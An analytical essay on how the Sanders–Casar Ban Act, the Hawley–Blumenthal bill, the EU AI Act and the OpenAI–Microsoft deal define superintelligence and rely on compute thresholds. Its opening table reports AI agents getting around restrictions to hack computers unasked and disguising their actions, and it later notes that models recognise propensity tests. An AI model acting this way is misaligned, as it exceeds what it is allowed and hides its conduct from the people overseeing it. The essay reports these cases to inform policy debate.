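| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Capability in a test, conduct if nobody asked for it | Both Astra models did it in a test, and OpenAI's agents did it unasked in July |
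| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Capability | In 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its weapons threshold |
| Deceiving humans | Capability as Roll Call describes it, though the word also suggests conduct | Any model that can bluff in a game can deceive, and some of OpenAI's agents disguised their actions |
| Modifying its own functions | Capability | A coding agent with access to its own scaffold can rewrite it |

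Roll Call describes the traits it mentions as capacities, which greatly affects what a ban on deceptive models would cover. The law punishes people for fraud rather than for being able to deceive, as a good actor can. A ban on models with the capacity to deceive would cover nearly every capable language model, since they can all write a convincing lie for a character in a story. A ban on models that tend to deceive their operators would cover far fewer, but regulators would need propensity tests, which models increasingly recognise as tests.

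The word "displays" creates another problem. A capacity shows only when someone uses it or tests for it, so a developer could avoid evidence of a violation by not testing. Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, but this would partly solve the problem, because a court might well call it reckless to train a powerful model and deliberately avoid finding out what it could do.

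### Schlangen's objections and the sponsors' reasons

Schlangen's general complaint is that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This isn't a strong objection on its own, because governments also restrict nuclear weapons for the harm they could do. Sanders and Casar compare the bill's penalties to those for unlawfully developing such weapons, but the comparison is limited because a system that can automate AI research can also do a lot of useful programming.

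A better objection is that the bill would outlaw models that companies already have. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Schlangen allows that people could debate whether the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

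That last step is less certain than Schlangen suggests. If automating any part of AI research were enough, the ban would cover ordinary programs that search for good training settings, which engineers have used for years. A court might instead read the trait as automating the whole process, which agents that fail at about half of short research tasks can't do. The two readings would ban very different systems, so the bill needs a threshold. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids, and defendants would probably challenge the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence on that ground.

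The sponsors could accept that their bill covers existing models and reply that they intended it to. Sanders argues that company leaders admit they are losing control, so it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and told Cappelletti that a system smarter than people might act outside human control. If that is the danger, restricting a safe model does less harm than missing a dangerous one. Casar adds that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

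These are good reasons for a low threshold, but a permanent ban with a very low threshold conflicts with the rest of the bill. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and expressed excitement about possible medical breakthroughs. Stan reports that the pause on advanced AI would end once the new department had a full staff and clear rules. Companies could then apply for charters. If nearly every advanced model displayed a banned trait, the department would have very few models left to charter.

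The September summary suggests solving this problem by having the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This might work for weapons, because a developer can leave much of the relevant science out of the training data. It would be far harder for AI research, which consists largely of programming, mathematics and interpreting experiments. A model without those abilities would be of little use in a medical laboratory.

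Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. In November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Schlangen objects that the existing bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

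A separate bill could avoid some of the trouble by regulating what companies do, for example by requiring a named person to approve every training run that an AI system had designed. Inspectors could check the approvals in company records without deciding whether any model was superintelligent. Congress would still have to decide how much help from AI makes a person's approval a formality.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

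Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a different bill a year earlier, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938). Its definition of superintelligence also starts from human performance across most domains or tasks, but adds two requirements. The system must be able to operate autonomously for long periods, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, and it must have the potential to change its own functions in ways that could get around human control.

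These additions still concern what a system could do, although they sound like requirements on behaviour. A system that could work alone for six months would qualify even if it had never run for more than an hour. The definition doesn't require the system to be consistent or to have a track record. Elsewhere, the bill addresses actual misconduct by listing "scheming behavior" among the incidents it covers.

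The extra requirements make the definition narrower than the one in the Ban Act. A machine that only answered questions, however well, would not meet the autonomy requirement. That would be a serious gap in a ban, but it matters less in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, whose main duties apply to models with training compute above $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, whether or not they are superintelligent.

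Developers of those models would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. According to CongressDocket, the programme would include attempts to break through a model's safeguards and, where feasible, independent assessments. A company that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine for a full year would be $365 million, less than 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, so it might not deter the largest developers.

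Officials would mainly use the bill's definition of superintelligence to know what to watch for. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would have to propose options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The energy secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law. A mistaken judgement would therefore lead to a bad report, which Congress could ignore, rather than a prison sentence.

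The phrase "seems likely to arise" would require officials to forecast superintelligence as well as recognise it. Their forecasts could differ as widely as those of Sentinel's forecasters, so one official might start planning for nationalisation now while another reasonably waited.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, which they can't do with a test score. For an ordinary language model, engineers often use a rule of thumb:

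$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{11} \times 2 \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. The pause in the Ban Act, which Stan reports would start at $10^{25}$ operations, would cover this model, but the testing programme in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not.

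Regulators can check a developer's compute figure against its hardware. If 10,000 chips each do $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, they reach $10^{25}$ operations in about 29 days. If a company ran such a cluster for a year, its claim to have stayed below that threshold would be hard to believe unless it showed what else the chips had been doing.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", though these rules don't mention superintelligence. The main criterion for systemic risk is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model meets this criterion if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

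Training compute can overstate or understate a model's capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which puts it above the European threshold, although models trained with far less compute now outperform it. A developer that wastes half its compute on a failed method also gets a weaker model than expected for the total compute used.

The opposite mistake becomes more common as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ in three years, which is below all of these thresholds. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which transfers some of the ability with far less compute. Training compute also doesn't reflect what happens after training, so a million copies working together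 have the same figure as a single copy.

Changing the compute threshold can't fix both errors, because a lower threshold catches more of the efficient models but also more of the harmless ones. The European act handles this by treating the threshold as a presumption that can be challenged. A developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its compute, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. The Commission can also change the threshold. Officials still have to judge capability, but only in disputed cases.

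Compute seems most useful as an easy way to identify models that deserve a closer look. It can't define superintelligence, since some models passed $10^{25}$ operations years ago without being superintelligent in any serious sense of the word.

### Who writes, certifies and revises a definition

Aguilera Briones offers a way to compare definitions that public bodies might adopt. The framework, which concerns AGI but works equally well for superintelligence, rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

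- Competent evaluators could agree on whether a system meets it.
- It requires breadth across domains chosen in advance, or success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for.
- It makes clear whether the system has to be autonomous.
- It specifies the standard of comparison, such as which humans.
- It gives comparable results over time, and nobody can change the threshold after seeing a result.

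Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements the framework is meant to expose. OpenAI's charter definition of AGI is rated partial on all five. For example, it compares the system with human workers but doesn't specify how good the work has to be, how much supervision the system may have or what it may cost.

Neither bill sets a clear standard of comparison, because "human" could mean an average adult or the world's best specialist. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition is clearer on autonomy. It requires that a superintelligence be able to operate alone for a "long" time, though a court would still have to decide what "long" means. The Ban Act's main definition doesn't mention autonomy. Under the framework, a definition can either require autonomy or rule it irrelevant, but if it does neither, evaluators are left unsure whether a result counts when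 a person guided the system at each step.

The framework also audits the institutions behind a definition. It records who wrote the definition, who has a material interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal that decision, and who can revise the wording and what they must disclose. Aguilera Briones gives no rating for this audit, since a definition isn't false just because its author profits from it.

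Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless.

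On those terms, OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. Earlier, OpenAI's own board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, so the party that would benefit would also have certified the claim. An outside panel is a clear improvement. But experts can't verify a declaration without a criterion. If the panel had only the charter's wording, it would have to finish the definition itself by choosing which work to count and what quality to require. The fixed dates were a sensible precaution because they limited how much money depended on those choices.

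Under the Ban Act, Congress would write the definition, and a new department would enforce it with advice from a board of experts. The pause would last until the department had enough staff and had written its rules, so the department would also help decide when the pause ended. AI companies would benefit from a finding that their systems weren't superintelligent. The department might benefit from the opposite finding, because its powers and budget would depend on the danger. Courts could hear appeals, but judges would need outside experts to assess the tests, and many of those experts work for AI companies or receive money from them.

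Aguilera Briones is particularly concerned about countries that regulate with definitions written elsewhere. A government could store its data at home and build its own computing centres, yet still judge AI systems by a foreign company's threshold. The paper calls the ability to set, contest and certify such thresholds "definitional sovereignty". A country can adopt a foreign standard and keep this sovereignty as long as it can audit the standard, argue for changes, certify systems locally and abandon the standard if necessary. Aguilera Briones also warns that handing the definition to a domestic ministry or a favoured national company would only change who had captured it.

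The framework is more useful as a list of questions than as a source of ratings. Aguilera Briones worked alone, and no one has yet shown that other raters would reach the same results. The criteria also rest on the assumption that a definition should support a public yes-or-no verdict. That suits a ban or a contract better than a programme like the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which needs an early warning.

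### "Super intelligence" as an official name for AI

Since September, American officials have also used the word in a much broader sense. In the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal technical standards agency, now calls its general web page on AI *Super intelligence*. The page, created in 2017 and last changed on September 30, 2026, describes "super intelligence efforts" in research, testing and standards, but still links to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

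The new usage of "superintelligent" applies even to a spam filter. It doesn't distinguish capability from behaviour, or a strong system from a weak one, so no test could show that an AI system failed to qualify.

Renaming a web page doesn't change the law. If Congress passed the Ban Act, courts would apply the act's definition, and spam filters would stay legal. Laws that already refer to "artificial intelligence" also keep their meaning, because neither a president nor an agency can amend a statute by using a different word.

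The risk is greater for documents that use the word without defining it. If the United States and another government promised to keep superintelligence under human control, American officials could take this to cover all AI, including software that times traffic lights, while the other government might apply it only to machines far more capable than people. On the second reading, the promise might not yet apply to anything. Each government could accuse the other of breaking the agreement and be right by its own definition.

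This could become a practical problem because the Ban Act would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligent AI. Sanders has also urged Trump to seek such a ban with China's president, Xi Jinping. Trump told reporters and diplomats that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He was talking about a race in AI as a whole, whereas Sanders wants to ban a kind of machine. Negotiators would have to specify in the agreement what counts as superintelligence, who would test a system and which humans it had to outperform.
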